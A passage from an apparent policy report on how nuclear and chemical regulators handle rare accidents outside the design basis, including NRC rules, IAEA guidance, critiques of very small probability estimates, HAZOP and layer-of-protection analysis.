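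The thresholds were still a proposal in autumn 2026. They would bind companies that apply at least 180 days after a final rule takes effect, and existing owners could adopt them voluntarily. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* covers a different rule, on reusing government test data. The NRC called that rule its first major change to reactor regulations under the president's order. The article also quotes NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell, who told Congress in May that the agency had lost its most experienced people. That loss matters for numerical thresholds because reviewers need experience to notice a bad estimate. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) reports that the NRC narrowed the advisory committee's role in November.

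### The chance that the argument is wrong

All these schemes need a frequency estimate for an event that has probably never happened at the plant in question. The estimate comes from an argument that may be wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows why this matters most when the estimated probability is very small.

When an expert reports that an accident has a probability of one in a billion, the number holds only if the expert's argument is sound. Let X be the accident and A the statement that the argument is sound. The probability of the accident is then

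P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

The expert has supplied only the first factor, P(X given A). Suppose the estimate is 10⁻⁷ per year, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the accident has a one in a thousand chance of happening in a given year if it is. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁷ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶.

This is eleven times the original estimate, and about 91% of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. With the same two assumptions, an estimate of 10⁻⁴ rises by only 1%, an estimate of 10⁻⁶ doubles, and an estimate of 10⁻⁹ rises a thousandfold. Under these assumptions the total stays at about 10⁻⁶ or above, however small the original estimate, so a single argument would not be enough to show that an event falls below the 10⁻⁷ test for nearby hazards or NEI's limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷.

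Ord and colleagues use error rates from other fields to support a figure of one in a thousand for the chance of a flaw. A statistical model of retractions from medical journals suggests that 0.1–1% of papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying. These rates are a rough guide to reactor engineering, and many of the mistakes would not change a conclusion. But a plant's risk assessment contains thousands of steps, far more than a typical retracted paper, so it has more places where an error could occur.

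The other assumption, the chance of the accident if the argument is flawed, is weaker, and Ord and colleagues admit that it is generally even harder to estimate. If analysts wrongly dismiss one route to a meltdown, its true frequency might be 10⁻⁴ per year instead of 10⁻³. The correction would then add only 10⁻⁷, and the original estimate would double instead of rising elevenfold. If the chance of a flaw were also one in a hundred, the result would return to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. The factor of eleven is therefore an illustration, since the formula doesn't show which figures are right. But it seems robust that the chance of a mistake can easily dominate an estimate of 10⁻⁷.

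An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations, and Ord and colleagues estimate the chance of each failure separately. In reactor safety, the theory might be the physics of boiling water, which engineers understand fairly well. The model is more likely to be wrong. An analyst who treats two diesel generators as independent when they share an oil tank will get the wrong answer even if the physics and arithmetic are right. Calculations go wrong through slips such as missing minus signs or mixed-up units, which destroyed a Mars spacecraft in 1999.

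Suppose the theory is adequate with probability 0.9999, the model with probability 0.99 and the calculation with probability 0.999. The whole argument is then sound with probability

0.9999 × 0.99 × 0.999 ≈ 0.989,

and nearly all of the remaining 1.1% comes from the model. Checking the arithmetic again would hardly help.

According to Ord and colleagues, a flawed argument could just as well overstate an ordinary risk as understate it, but possible overstatement hardly matters when the estimate is very low. If the estimate is 10⁻⁷, correcting a mistake can lower it by at most 10⁻⁷ but can raise it by far more. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme example, in which a physicist discussing fears that a particle collider might create a dangerous black hole spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance that he had missed something was vastly greater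 than that, so the figure is almost useless as a guide to the actual risk.

Ord and colleagues argue that the problem is not hopeless, even though every argument could contain a flaw, because a second, independent argument helps. If two such arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only one in a million. Defence in depth can work this way when one team shows that the pumps will keep the core cool and another shows that the building will contain the release if they don't. But arguments can have common-cause failures, just as diesel generators can. If both teams rely on the same short flood record, a flood missing from it can undermine both conclusions.

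### Predicted meltdowns and the worldwide record

Engineers cannot confirm from operating experience that an event's frequency is below a cut-off of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year. By a standard rule of thumb, if an event has not happened in *n* reactor-years, they can be 95% confident that its frequency is below 3/*n*. Meeting the cut-off would therefore take six million reactor-years without the event, or more than 13,000 years of operation for the world's roughly 440 reactors. Severe core damage from all causes combined has happened often enough to be counted, which gives nuclear engineers at least one test that AI developers lack.

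Commercial power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). Three accidents have caused severe core damage, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, so the three accidents severely damaged five reactor cores. That is one accident per 6,700 reactor-years, approximately (1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year), or one damaged core per 4,000 reactor-years (2.5 × 10⁻⁴). Counting accidents in which only a little fuel melted, such as those at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980, would double the number of accidents.

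One tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, so counting accidents is better than counting reactors for testing whether accidents happen more often than predicted, though counting reactors is better for estimating how many cores will melt. Neither count measures harm. The containment building at Three Mile Island held most of the radioactive material, while the release from Chernobyl spread across Europe.

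The first large US risk assessment, the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 (also called WASH-1400), put the frequency of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. At that rate, 20,000 reactor-years would produce one accident on average, and the chance of three or more would be about 8%. The record is worse than the prediction but does not refute it. Many later assessments give figures nearer 10⁻⁵. If that had been the fleet's average throughout its history, the expected number of accidents would have been 0.2, and the chance of three or more about 0.1%. The designers of some new reactors claim frequencies below 10⁻⁶.

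*Global risk of radioactive fallout after major nuclear reactor accidents* (Lelieveld, Kunkel and Lawrence, 2012) focuses on large releases, so it leaves out Three Mile Island and counts the four reactors at Chernobyl and Fukushima over about 14,500 reactor-years. This gives one major accident in about 3,600 reactor-years, which the paper rounds to one in 5,000.

Rangel and Lévêque dispute simple calculations of this kind in *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents?* (2014). They argue that the usual statistical methods are wrong to treat accidents as independent events, and they use a model that gives recent years more weight. Even with this model, Fukushima raised their estimate of the risk of a meltdown in the following year by a factor of ten.

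Defenders of risk assessment have a more basic objection, which is that each assessment describes one plant. Chernobyl's reactor was a Soviet design with an unstable core and no containment building of the Western kind, and its record may be irrelevant to a reactor in Ohio. Many published frequencies also leave out earthquakes and floods, so a tsunami cannot prove them wrong. That is fair to the analysts, but it gives little comfort to someone who wants to know how often reactors melt. (At Fukushima, the owner had calculated that a much higher wave was possible and had not yet raised its defences.)

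Restricting the comparison to similar plants makes it fairer but weaker. US reactors have run for about 5,000 reactor-years with one severe accident. If the true frequency were 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, the chance of at least one accident would be 22%, and at 10⁻⁵ it would still be 5%. The American record is therefore compatible with the *Reactor Safety Study*'s estimate and with one several times lower, but it is far from confirming 10⁻⁶.

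### Downer's critique

In *Rational Accidents* (2024), the sociologist John Downer argues that engineers cannot establish by tests and calculations that a complex machine will almost never fail catastrophically. No test reproduces everything that will happen in service, so engineers have to judge which differences matter. They also have to judge how independent backup systems are when a calculation relies on them. Small errors in these judgements are tolerable at ordinary levels of reliability, but when the claim is one failure in a million years, a small error can be larger than the whole estimate. Downer's argument is close to that of Ord and colleagues, though he reaches it by studying how engineers work.

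Airliners are the obvious counterexample because they are extremely reliable. Downer argues that this is because manufacturers change their designs slowly, large numbers of similar aircraft fly for many millions of hours, and manufacturers study every crash. They know that airliners are safe mainly from service experience. Reactors are fewer and more varied, and their serious accidents are too rare for engineers to learn as much from them. If he is right, a frequency of 10⁻⁷ for an aircraft system with a long service history deserves far more trust than the same number for a new reactor.

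Downer's *Disowning Fukushima* (2014) describes how experts defended reactor risk assessment after the accident. Some argued that the calculations had not failed, because nobody had claimed that the plant could survive a tsunami that large. Others argued that the failure had no bearing on other countries' plants or assessments, that the calculations would have been sound if people had followed the rules, or that engineers had since corrected the faults. Downer objects that people can make such replies after any accident, so no accident would count against the method.

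This is a good reason to distrust the replies taken together, but some of them are true. Reactors differ, and owners have made improvements that should reduce risk. US plants changed their control rooms, training and instruments after Three Mile Island, and many added portable pumps and generators after Fukushima. These measures protect against several kinds of accident, including some that nobody predicted. An analyst who ignored them and averaged over the whole history of nuclear power would probably overestimate the risk from a modern plant.

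It is harder to say how much the equipment and procedures introduced since Fukushima have reduced the frequency of severe accidents. There were three such accidents in about 14,500 reactor-years up to and including Fukushima, and there have been none in the roughly 6,000 reactor-years since. At the old rate, we would expect about 1.2 accidents in the later period, with a nearly 30% chance of none. The accident-free years since 2011 are therefore weak evidence of improvement. The case for improvement rests mostly on engineering arguments about the new equipment and procedures, which can be flawed in the same ways as the earlier arguments.

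## Events beyond the design basis: what is still required for them

After Fukushima, US nuclear plants bought portable pumps and generators for accidents outside the design basis, and federal rules require owners to keep them. The NRC had imposed similar requirements for particular accidents long before 2011. According to the NRC glossary entry *Beyond design-basis accidents*, analysts study accidents outside the design basis to understand what a design can withstand. Owners must install new hardware for some of these accidents but may not have to do anything for others.

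### A reactor that fails to shut down

A scram shuts a reactor down quickly by inserting control rods into the core. Sensors trigger one automatically after fairly ordinary faults, such as a turbine stopping. If the rods stay out, the core keeps producing power that the plant may no longer be able to carry away, and the pressure can rise enough to damage the cooling system. Engineers call this an anticipated transient without scram, meaning an expected disturbance followed by a failed automatic shutdown.

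The trip system, which triggers the scram, has duplicate sensors, circuits and breakers and still works after any single failure. Designers therefore did not have to assume that all of it failed, which left the accident outside the design basis. However, a common cause could disable the duplicates together. According to *Anticipated Transient Without Scram*, a history by the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, the AEC set an objective in 1973 that failed scrams should cause serious off-site harm less than once in ten million reactor-years. Engineers then disagreed for years about how reliable the trip system was.

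Two incidents made the problem harder to dismiss. In 1980, 76 of the 185 control rods at Browns Ferry 3 in Alabama did not go fully into the core when operators shut the reactor down. In February 1983, the two breakers that should have released the rods at Salem 1 in New Jersey both failed to open, twice in four days, and the operators had to shut the reactor down by hand. The same kind of part had stuck in both breakers. In *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 Related to Anticipated Transients Without Scram*, NRC executive director Dircks (1983) asked the commissioners to approve a rule, and they adopted one in June 1984.

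NRC's *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Anticipated Transient Without Scram Rule*, a review from 2003, names uncertainty about the trip system's reliability as a major reason for adopting the rule. The system probably fails less than once in 10,000 demands. But reactors scrammed automatically about four times a year in 1983, so at one failure in 10,000 the frequency of a failed scram would be

4 per year × 0.0001 = 0.0004 per year,

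or once in 2,500 years for one reactor and once in 25 years for a fleet of a hundred. Other equipment might still prevent a meltdown, but this is a high frequency for an accident outside the design basis.

The rule, reproduced in eCFR's *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events*, requires pressurized-water reactors to have separate equipment that starts the backup feedwater supply and stops the turbine. Pressurized-water reactors from two manufacturers also need a second scram system. Boiling-water reactors need another way of inserting the rods, a system that injects a boron solution to absorb neutrons, and an automatic cut-off for the pumps that circulate water through the core. All of this equipment must work reliably, and the backup scram and feedwater controls must differ from the existing trip system and be independent of it. The rule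 cites quality guidance for components that are not safety-related, so owners may use equipment of a lower grade than a design-basis accident would require.

The NRC's 2003 review found that the rule had worked at reasonable cost. The staff's goal was that failed scrams should lead to conditions that could melt the core no more than once in 100,000 reactor-years. (The 1973 objective counted a different outcome, so the two figures are not directly comparable.) All four groups of reactors met the goal on average, though a few plants did not. This was partly because automatic scrams fell from four a year to one every two years, a reduction the Commission had recommended but not required. That alone cut the frequency of failed scrams by a factor of eight.

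The trip system's estimated failure probability still ranged from 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ per demand, a factor of about 30, and the NRC expected that narrowing this range would take many more years of operation. The review also describes a cause of failure that nobody had considered when writing the rule. Fuel that stays in a reactor longer can distort, and some control rods had gone in slowly or only part of the way.

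### Losing all alternating-current power

The NRC calls the earlier example, in which a cooling pump loses both the grid and its diesel generators, a station blackout. Batteries may still supply direct current, but they cannot run large pumps. Losing both diesels counts as more than a single failure, so a blackout was outside the design basis for much the same reason as the failed scram.

The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 suggested that blackouts could contribute substantially to the risk of a meltdown. Operating experience also suggested that grid connections and emergency generators might be less reliable than designers had expected. In 1988 the NRC adopted the blackout rule, 10 CFR 50.63, which requires each water-cooled plant to be able to keep the core cooled and the containment intact for a specified time without alternating current, and then recover from the blackout.

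The time depends on how many emergency generators the plant has, how reliable they are, how often the site loses the grid, and how long it would probably take to restore power. For most US plants, it was four or eight hours. Some owners showed that batteries and steam-driven pumps would last that long, while others relied on an additional generator.

Suppose a plant suffers a blackout 0.00012 times per year, as in the earlier example with shared causes of diesel failure, and that power returns within four hours on nine occasions out of ten. A plant that can cope for four hours then overheats

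0.00012 × 0.1 = 0.000012 times per year,

or about once in 83,000 years, which is a tenfold improvement. But an event that destroys power lines for days may also destroy the diesels. If half of all blackouts last longer than four hours, the frequency is 0.00006 per year and the improvement is only twofold. The rule therefore protects plants well against ordinary grid failures and much less against a disaster that damages the whole region.

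After Fukushima, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, petitioned the NRC to set a minimum of eight hours and require further equipment and training for a 72-hour outage. The NRC answered the petition through a new rule on extreme natural events, *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019), and did not put these times into the blackout rule.

### Realistic analysis and cliff edges

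Under the NRC's definition of a station blackout, analysts need not assume a broken pipe or a further single failure at the same time. They can also count on ordinary equipment if it is likely to work. Analysis of events beyond the design basis is generally more realistic in this way than analysis of events within it.

The same calculated result is therefore less reassuring for a beyond-design-basis event. Suppose the fuel fails at 1,200 °C (the other figures are invented). If a pessimistic analysis of a pipe break gives a peak of 1,150 °C, the true peak would probably be far lower, perhaps 850 °C. If a realistic analysis of a blackout gives 1,150 °C, there are only 50 degrees of margin for model error, and the chance that the fuel fails might be one in three.

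Even so, there is a good case for realism. Operators need to know how long they really have before the fuel overheats and which pumps will probably still run. If an analysis assumed the worst about everything, operators might abandon a pump that could save the reactor, and owners might spend money on the wrong equipment.

Realistic analysis is riskiest near a cliff edge, such as the top of a flood wall. Suppose the wall protects a plant from floods up to five metres, and the diesels and switchgear are in a basement behind it. A flood of 5.1 metres, only slightly higher, may fill the basement and disable all this equipment at once. If a five-metre flood comes once in 10,000 years, a 5.1-metre flood is almost as frequent, so the plant loses all its emergency power almost as often as water reaches the top of the wall. Without the cliff edge, only a much larger and rarer flood would do that much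 harm.

Engineers look for cliff edges by analysing progressively worse versions of an event and noting what fails, especially what fails together. The remedies are often simple, such as watertight doors or a generator on higher ground. *Strategies for Nuclear Structures Under DEC, BDBA and Unforeseen Events* (Liu, 2025) reports that the two Fukushima reactors on higher ground kept emergency power and avoided a meltdown. A cliff edge can also depend on time. A plant relying on batteries may cope for four hours, then soon lose control of its last cooling pump.

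### Design extension conditions and practical elimination

The IAEA's main design standard, last revised in 2016, requires designers to account for some accidents worse than those in the design basis. Designers choose these "design extension conditions" using engineering judgement, deterministic analysis and risk assessment. Some, such as a blackout, involve several failures without serious fuel damage, and others involve a melted core. The plant must have features to deal with them, and any protective measures for the public must be limited in area and duration. Designers may use realistic rather than conservative assumptions to analyse these conditions.

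In Canada, according to Liu, an engineer at a Canadian reactor company, design-basis accidents go down to a frequency of about 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, and design extension conditions lie below that. Engineers may apply relaxed acceptance criteria to design extension conditions, such as allowing the concrete in a containment building to crack as long as the building still performs its safety function. Liu considers relaxed criteria insufficient for accidents nobody foresaw, because designers cannot check a building against a load they have not thought of.

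Some accidents would be too severe even for these features. The IAEA wants designers to have "practically eliminated" any conditions that could cause a large release, or a release too early for people to take shelter or leave. They can do this in two ways:

- They can show that the conditions are physically impossible. For instance, hydrogen cannot burn in a containment building full of nitrogen, as long as no oxygen gets in.
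- They can show with high confidence that the conditions are extremely unlikely. The sudden rupture of the reactor vessel is the usual example. No emergency pump could keep the core covered afterwards, so engineers rely on the quality of the steel, careful manufacture and repeated inspection.

A calculated frequency of 10⁻⁸ per year does not meet the requirement of "high confidence" if the model behind it is doubtful, which is the problem Ord and colleagues describe. Under the IAEA's guidance, designers should not claim practical elimination merely because an estimate falls below a numerical cut-off. They also need evidence about the physics, the design and how well operators will maintain the protection over the plant's life.

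The IAEA asks for the strongest proof where the plant would have the least protection if that proof were wrong. This seems right to both methodical critics and defenders of risk assessment, but it differs from the NRC's 2026 draft thresholds, which depend on frequency alone. Liu's version of the Canadian table places even practically eliminated conditions under the last level of defence in depth, which aims to limit the consequences of a release.

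### Portable equipment and the 2019 rule

In March 2012 the NRC ordered US nuclear plant owners to prepare for extreme natural events, and in 2019 it turned the order into a general rule, 10 CFR 50.155. eCFR's *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events* requires owners to assume that the plant has lost all alternating-current power and normal access to the river, sea or other body of water that takes away its heat. Owners do not have to estimate how often a particular earthquake or flood would happen. They must have a strategy for cooling the reactor and the spent fuel and for protecting the containment, across the whole site and for as long as necessary. The strategy must include bringing in help and equipment from elsewhere.

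Because the strategy starts from the damage, it can work whatever the cause. A portable pump can replace one disabled by a flood or an earthquake. The rule also requires guidelines for fires and explosions that destroy large areas of a plant, and instruments that let staff read the spent-fuel pool's water level remotely.

Some commenters wanted the NRC to assume the loss of battery power as well, as had happened at Fukushima. The main analysis still assumes working batteries, but NRC guidance includes fallback measures in case they fail. Staff would run steam-driven pumps by hand and take some readings with portable meters.

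Owners need only ensure that the equipment has enough capacity and is reasonably protected against natural events as large as those in the plant's original design basis. NRC explains that the standard depends on how the equipment is used. For example, a permanently installed pump may have to meet strict safety-related requirements for its design-basis job but lighter ones for its role in the strategy for extreme events.

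Oddly, the rule requires equipment for beyond-design-basis events to be protected only against events of design-basis size. Suppose a plant's original design flood is five metres, and a newer study finds that seven is possible. An owner who stores the portable pump at 5.5 metres can comply, but a six-metre flood may ruin both the plant's own pumps and the portable one.

Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Guts a Critical Safety Regulation* (2019) reports that when owners reassessed flood hazards after Fukushima, about two-thirds of US plants faced hazards beyond their original design. At the Palisades plant in Michigan, the new estimate of the flood level from intense local rain was more than 25 feet above the level in the original design.

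NRC staff had wanted owners to protect the portable equipment against these updated hazards. Their draft also required drills, adequate staff and communications, and a way to estimate radiation doses from several damaged reactors or fuel pools at once. In January 2019 the commissioners voted 3–2 to remove these requirements. Exchange Monitor's *Divided NRC Approves Post-Fukushima Nuclear Safety Rule* reports that the estimated cost fell from $1.7 million per site to about $110,000.

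The majority based its decision on the backfit rule, which limits the NRC's power to impose new requirements on existing plants. The NRC must normally show that a change is necessary for adequate protection or that it would improve safety substantially enough to justify its cost. According to *Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 2019), the memorandum recording the decision, the majority considered the 2012 orders sufficient for adequate protection and saw no substantial gain from making the guidance on drills and staffing mandatory. The NRC would address updated flood and earthquake hazards plant by plant. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Commissioners Disagree on Final Rulemaking in Response to Fukushima Accident* (2019), sees the vote as part of the Commission's wider effort to apply the backfit rule more strictly.

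Jeff Baran, one of the two dissenters, called the decision "a complete U-turn" in a letter to senators (NRC, 2019). He wrote that the commissioners had repeatedly and unanimously found protection against the updated hazards necessary, and that no public comment had questioned the need for it. He accepted that the NRC could order changes at individual plants, but said it had never meant such orders to replace the general rule. The other dissenter, Stephen Burns, thought the changes significantly weakened the rule, although he had himself asked the NRC to drop a requirement for guidelines on managing severe accidents in *Chairman Burns Comments on SECY-15-0065* (2015).

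The majority's case is reasonable for drills and staffing. NRC guidance still covers both, including a drill every eight years, and every operating plant had already checked that its staff could carry out the urgent steps in time. Plants had also installed the dose-assessment system voluntarily. The case is much weaker for floods, where the dispute is whether the pumps will be usable at all. Plant-by-plant orders could solve this, but only if the NRC issues them to every plant with a serious gap.

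### What the 2026 revisions change

The rule on extreme events had not changed by 10 July 2026, when the eCFR still listed only the original 2019 text. The summary of major provisions in the NRC's July 2026 licensing proposal does not mention any change to that rule or to the older rules on blackouts and failed scrams. Those older rules apply only to water-cooled reactors.

The NRC has moved to end a different requirement outside the design basis, under which applicants for new reactors must show that the core would stay cool or the containment intact if a large airliner hit the plant. Nuclear News' *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO* (2025) reports that the agency proposed to let this requirement expire on 8 January 2027 because it had concluded that the increase in safety did not justify the cost. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline*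 (2026) lists the sunset rule, the wider measure that contained this proposal, as completed in January 2026.

The July proposal would also revise emergency planning, the one layer that depends little on which accident happens. *No emergency planning zones for SMRs?* (2020), from Beyond Nuclear International, a group that opposes nuclear power, describes emergency planning as protection in case a release occurs despite all the other requirements. Existing plants must hold drills with off-site emergency services at least every two years.

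Calling most of these accidents "excluded" is therefore misleading, because owners usually still have to do something about them, even though they need not meet the full design-basis standard. The term best fits events below the lowest cut-off in the NRC's draft guide.

| Event class | Proof required | Equipment standard | Emergency planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design-basis accident (US) | Pessimistic analysis, with a single failure | Safety-related | General site plan and regular drills |
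| Failed automatic shutdown (US, 1984) | Evidence that the required equipment is adequate | Reliable; backup controls independent of the trip system; need not be safety-related | Same site plan |
| Blackout (US, 1988) | Analysis showing that the plant can cope for a specified time | Enough capacity for that time; need not all be safety-related | Same site plan |
| Extreme natural event (US, 2019) | A workable strategy that starts from assumed damage | Enough capacity; reasonable protection against events of design-basis size | Same site plan, plus help from off the site |
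| Design extension condition (IAEA) | Analysis, which may be realistic | Able to work in the conditions of the accident | Measures limited in area and duration must be enough |
| Practically eliminated condition (IAEA) | Physical impossibility, or extreme unlikelihood with high confidence | Whatever features the proof relies on, maintained for the plant's life | Remains as a last layer |
| Event below the lowest cut-off (US draft guide, 2026) | Upper bound on frequency below 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year | None, unless another rule applies | No separate duty; any site plan still applies |

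## Credible scenarios in chemical process safety

Nuclear regulators specify many of the accidents that designers must plan for, such as a break in the largest cooling pipe. Chemical plants are too varied for that. One site may make chlorine while another stores petrol, so a team at each plant usually has to draw up its own list of accidents and decide which are credible.

### Searching for scenarios

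The most common search method is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which dates from the late 1960s. Kazarians and Busby (2018) describe how it works in *Use of Simplified Risk Assessment Methodology in the Process Industry*. A team of people who know the plant divides it into sections. For each section, they combine the design parameters, such as flow, temperature, pressure and level, with seven guidewords: no, less, more, part of, as well as, reverse and other than. For example, "more" and "pressure" give higher pressure, and "reverse" and "flow" give liquid running backwards. The team then asks what could cause each deviation and how bad the result would be if none of the safeguards worked.

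Suppose one section is a reactor vessel full of hot flammable liquid. When the team considers "higher pressure", it notes that the feed controller could fail, and that the vessel might then burst and kill several people. The vessel has two safeguards, an automatic shutdown that stops the feed and a relief valve that opens when the pressure gets too high. The team places the scenario on a risk matrix, a grid of severity against likelihood, and recommends changes if the risk is too high.

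The team can drop a scenario at several points. It may find no cause for a deviation and write "no credible cause" on the worksheet. It may think of a cause, such as a worker connecting the wrong chemical to the feed line, and reject it because nobody in the room has seen that happen. Or it may accept the cause but doubt that the consequences would be severe. *Are Your Credits Worthy?* (Lay, Long and colleagues, 2012), written by staff of OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, gives examples of how uncertainty enters such studies. A team may reject scenarios as non-credible because its own experience is limited, or rely on industry data that do not fit the plant. In early British safety reports, operators also often dismissed severe but unlikely accidents as "non credible" based on assumptions they did not justify.

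A risk matrix can rely on past experience even when its likelihood categories are numerical. In an example from Kazarians and Busby, the lowest category covers events below 10⁻⁴ per year and includes accidents that have "not occurred in the industry". But fifty plants using a process for twenty years without a certain accident provide only 1,000 plant-years of experience. By the rule of thumb for events that have never happened, the accident's frequency is then probably below 0.003 per year, a bound thirty times the category's limit. For a new process, the absence of an accident is even weaker evidence that it is rare.

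A team can also miss scenarios by searching carefully in the wrong place. Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy, reviewed fifty major accidents over 25 years and judged that all had been foreseeable. The companies either had not maintained protections they knew they needed, or lacked protections for start-up, shutdown or maintenance because they had never analysed those procedures. The consultancy sells such analyses, and hindsight makes any accident look more foreseeable, but a plant's start-up procedure is an obvious thing to analyse.

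### What "credible" means

The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), run by the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, publishes many of the industry's handbooks. The *CCPS Process Safety Glossary* defines the worst credible case as the one with the most severe consequences that people consider "plausible or reasonably believable". This definition specifies no frequency threshold, so two teams with different experience can reach opposite conclusions about the same tank.

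Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, defines a credible event more broadly in its glossary, as one that is "possible even though rare". By that definition, a tank rupture that happens once in ten million years is credible. The definition excludes hardly anything that is physically possible, so a team that took it literally would have more scenarios than it could analyze.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) instead uses foreseeability as a criterion, without stating a frequency. Under its *Safety report assessment guidance (technical aspects)*, operators of major-hazard sites should demonstrate how their measures will prevent "foreseeable failures" that could lead to major accidents. An accident that has already happened at a similar plant would be hard to call unforeseeable, however rare it is. Operators analyse a representative set of major accident scenarios, and according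 to HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, they cannot leave the regulator to decide whether their precautions are sufficient.

The European Union's Seveso directives, which cover major chemical accidents, have prompted more detailed criteria. *Reference criteria for the identification of accident scenarios* (Tugnoli, Gyenes and colleagues, 2013), a study from the University of Bologna and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, combines several grounds for keeping or dropping a scenario. Some are physical. For example, analysts can exclude a runaway reaction in a tank of liquefied natural gas because the gas does not react in that way. Other grounds are the scenario's estimated frequency and how often it appears in records of past accidents.

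These bases for "credible" can give different answers. A meteor strike on a chemical plant is physically possible, and astronomers can estimate how often meteors fall, but *Black Swans and Meteors* (2017) observes that few people would blame a team for dismissing one. The paper argues that "credible" is as meaningless as "worst" unless it is defined, because each team otherwise makes up a definition as it goes along. Schmidt and Vega-Westhoff (2018), in *Rare But Conceivable*, try to supply a definition by estimating how often such events would strike a particular site.

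A numerical cut-off would make it easier for an outsider to challenge a dismissal, but it would not make teams agree. Lay and colleagues cite a European project in which seven well-qualified teams analysed the same hypothetical ammonia store. Their estimates of frequency and consequences typically differed by a factor of 100 to 1,000. With a cut-off of 10⁻⁶ per year, one team might estimate 10⁻⁵ and keep a scenario while another estimated 10⁻⁸ and dropped it.

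Engineers have the same trouble judging how large a credible accident could be. Guidance on where to put offices and control rooms on a site often recommends analysing the "maximum credible event". *Facility Siting* (2021) reports that companies assume a wide range of release sizes for this event, and that the choice depends heavily on the site's history and the personal experience of the company's specialists.

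Physical impossibility seems the best reason to exclude a scenario, because it doesn't require estimating how often anything fails. But few of the accidents that worry people are physically impossible. For those that are possible, a team's experience is useful evidence, though it should count for less when the team knows only one plant.

### Worst cases and alternative cases

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs a Risk Management Program, set out in 40 CFR Part 68, for sites that hold more than a threshold amount of certain toxic or flammable substances. As CustomsMobile's *40 CFR 68.20* shows, the owner of every covered site must analyse one worst-case release, or sometimes several. The owner may not skip this by arguing that a release is too unlikely to be credible.

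EPA's *How many worst-case release scenarios must be analyzed* explains that the worst case under 40 CFR 68.25 is the release with the greatest distance to an "endpoint", a specified level of toxic concentration, heat or blast. According to a summary by South Carolina's environmental regulator, SCDHEC, owners must assume a release of the largest amount held in any single vessel or pipe. They may take into account administrative controls, such as a rule that a tank is never more than half full, and passive protection, such as a wall around the tank, but not an alarm or an automatic valve, because it might not work.

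Most owners must also analyse at least one "alternative" release under 40 CFR 68.28. EPA requires this scenario to be more likely than the worst case and to have effects beyond the site, unless no such scenario exists. Owners must consider the plant's accidents over the past five years and the failures they found in their hazard analysis. J. J. Keller's *Risk Management Program* (2022) reproduces the rule's list of suggested scenarios, which begins with leaks from transfer hoses.

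For a tank holding 50 tonnes of toxic gas, the worst case is that all of it escapes in ten minutes, the time the rule prescribes for gases, at 5 tonnes a minute. For the alternative case, the owner might assume that a hose splits during unloading and leaks half a tonne a minute until a valve closes four minutes later, releasing 2 tonnes in total. The CCPS's worst credible case could fall in between, such as a broken pipe at the bottom of the tank that nobody can isolate.

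The two EPA cases serve different purposes. A fire brigade can practise for the split hose, but would learn little from practising only for the sudden loss of the whole tank. The worst case shows how many people the plant could harm if everything went wrong, and helps determine which rules apply. The Federal Register (1999) describes the lightest set of duties as minimal, and an owner can qualify for them only by showing, among other things, that the worst-case release would not reach the public.

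This is a bounding argument, like the one behind the maximum credible accident, and it needs no frequencies. It holds only if the worst case really is the worst. The EPA's version assumes that only one vessel empties, though an earthquake or an explosion could open several at once. The CCPS glossary also suggests that a worst case would probably not include the entire plant. Owners must analyse and report the worst case, but they do not have to make their plants able to withstand it.

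### A layer-of-protection calculation

Once a team has found a scenario, it can estimate whether the safeguards are good enough. The usual method is layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which several chemical companies developed in the 1990s and the CCPS described in a 2001 handbook. According to Kazarians and Busby, California requires oil refineries to use it or a similar method. An analyst takes one scenario at a time and multiplies the frequency of the initiating event by each protection's probability of failing when needed. The analyst rounds most of the values to powers of ten, usually in the cautious direction.

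In the reactor example, a typical figure for the failure of a controller is 0.1 per year. If the automatic shutdown and the relief valve each fail once in 100 demands, the vessel bursts

0.1 per year × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per year,

or once in 100,000 years.

The analyst compares this with a target the company's managers have chosen. In an example from Kazarians and Busby, the target for an accident that kills several people is 10⁻⁵ per year, so the reactor just meets it. If the managers had chosen 10⁻⁶, the company would need another protection that fails no more than once in ten demands.

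A protection counts only if it is independent of the initiating event and of the other protections. Suppose, though, that the liquid leaves a sticky deposit, which can block both the shutdown's pressure sensor and the inlet of the relief valve. If a tenth of each protection's failures come from deposits that disable both, the probability that both fail is

0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.0011.

The vessel now bursts about 0.00011 times per year, or once in roughly 9,000 years. That is eleven times the target, although neither protection has become less reliable. The controller also has a pressure sensor, and if a tenth of the controller's failures come from a deposit that blocks all three devices, the vessel bursts at least 0.01 times per year, or once a century.

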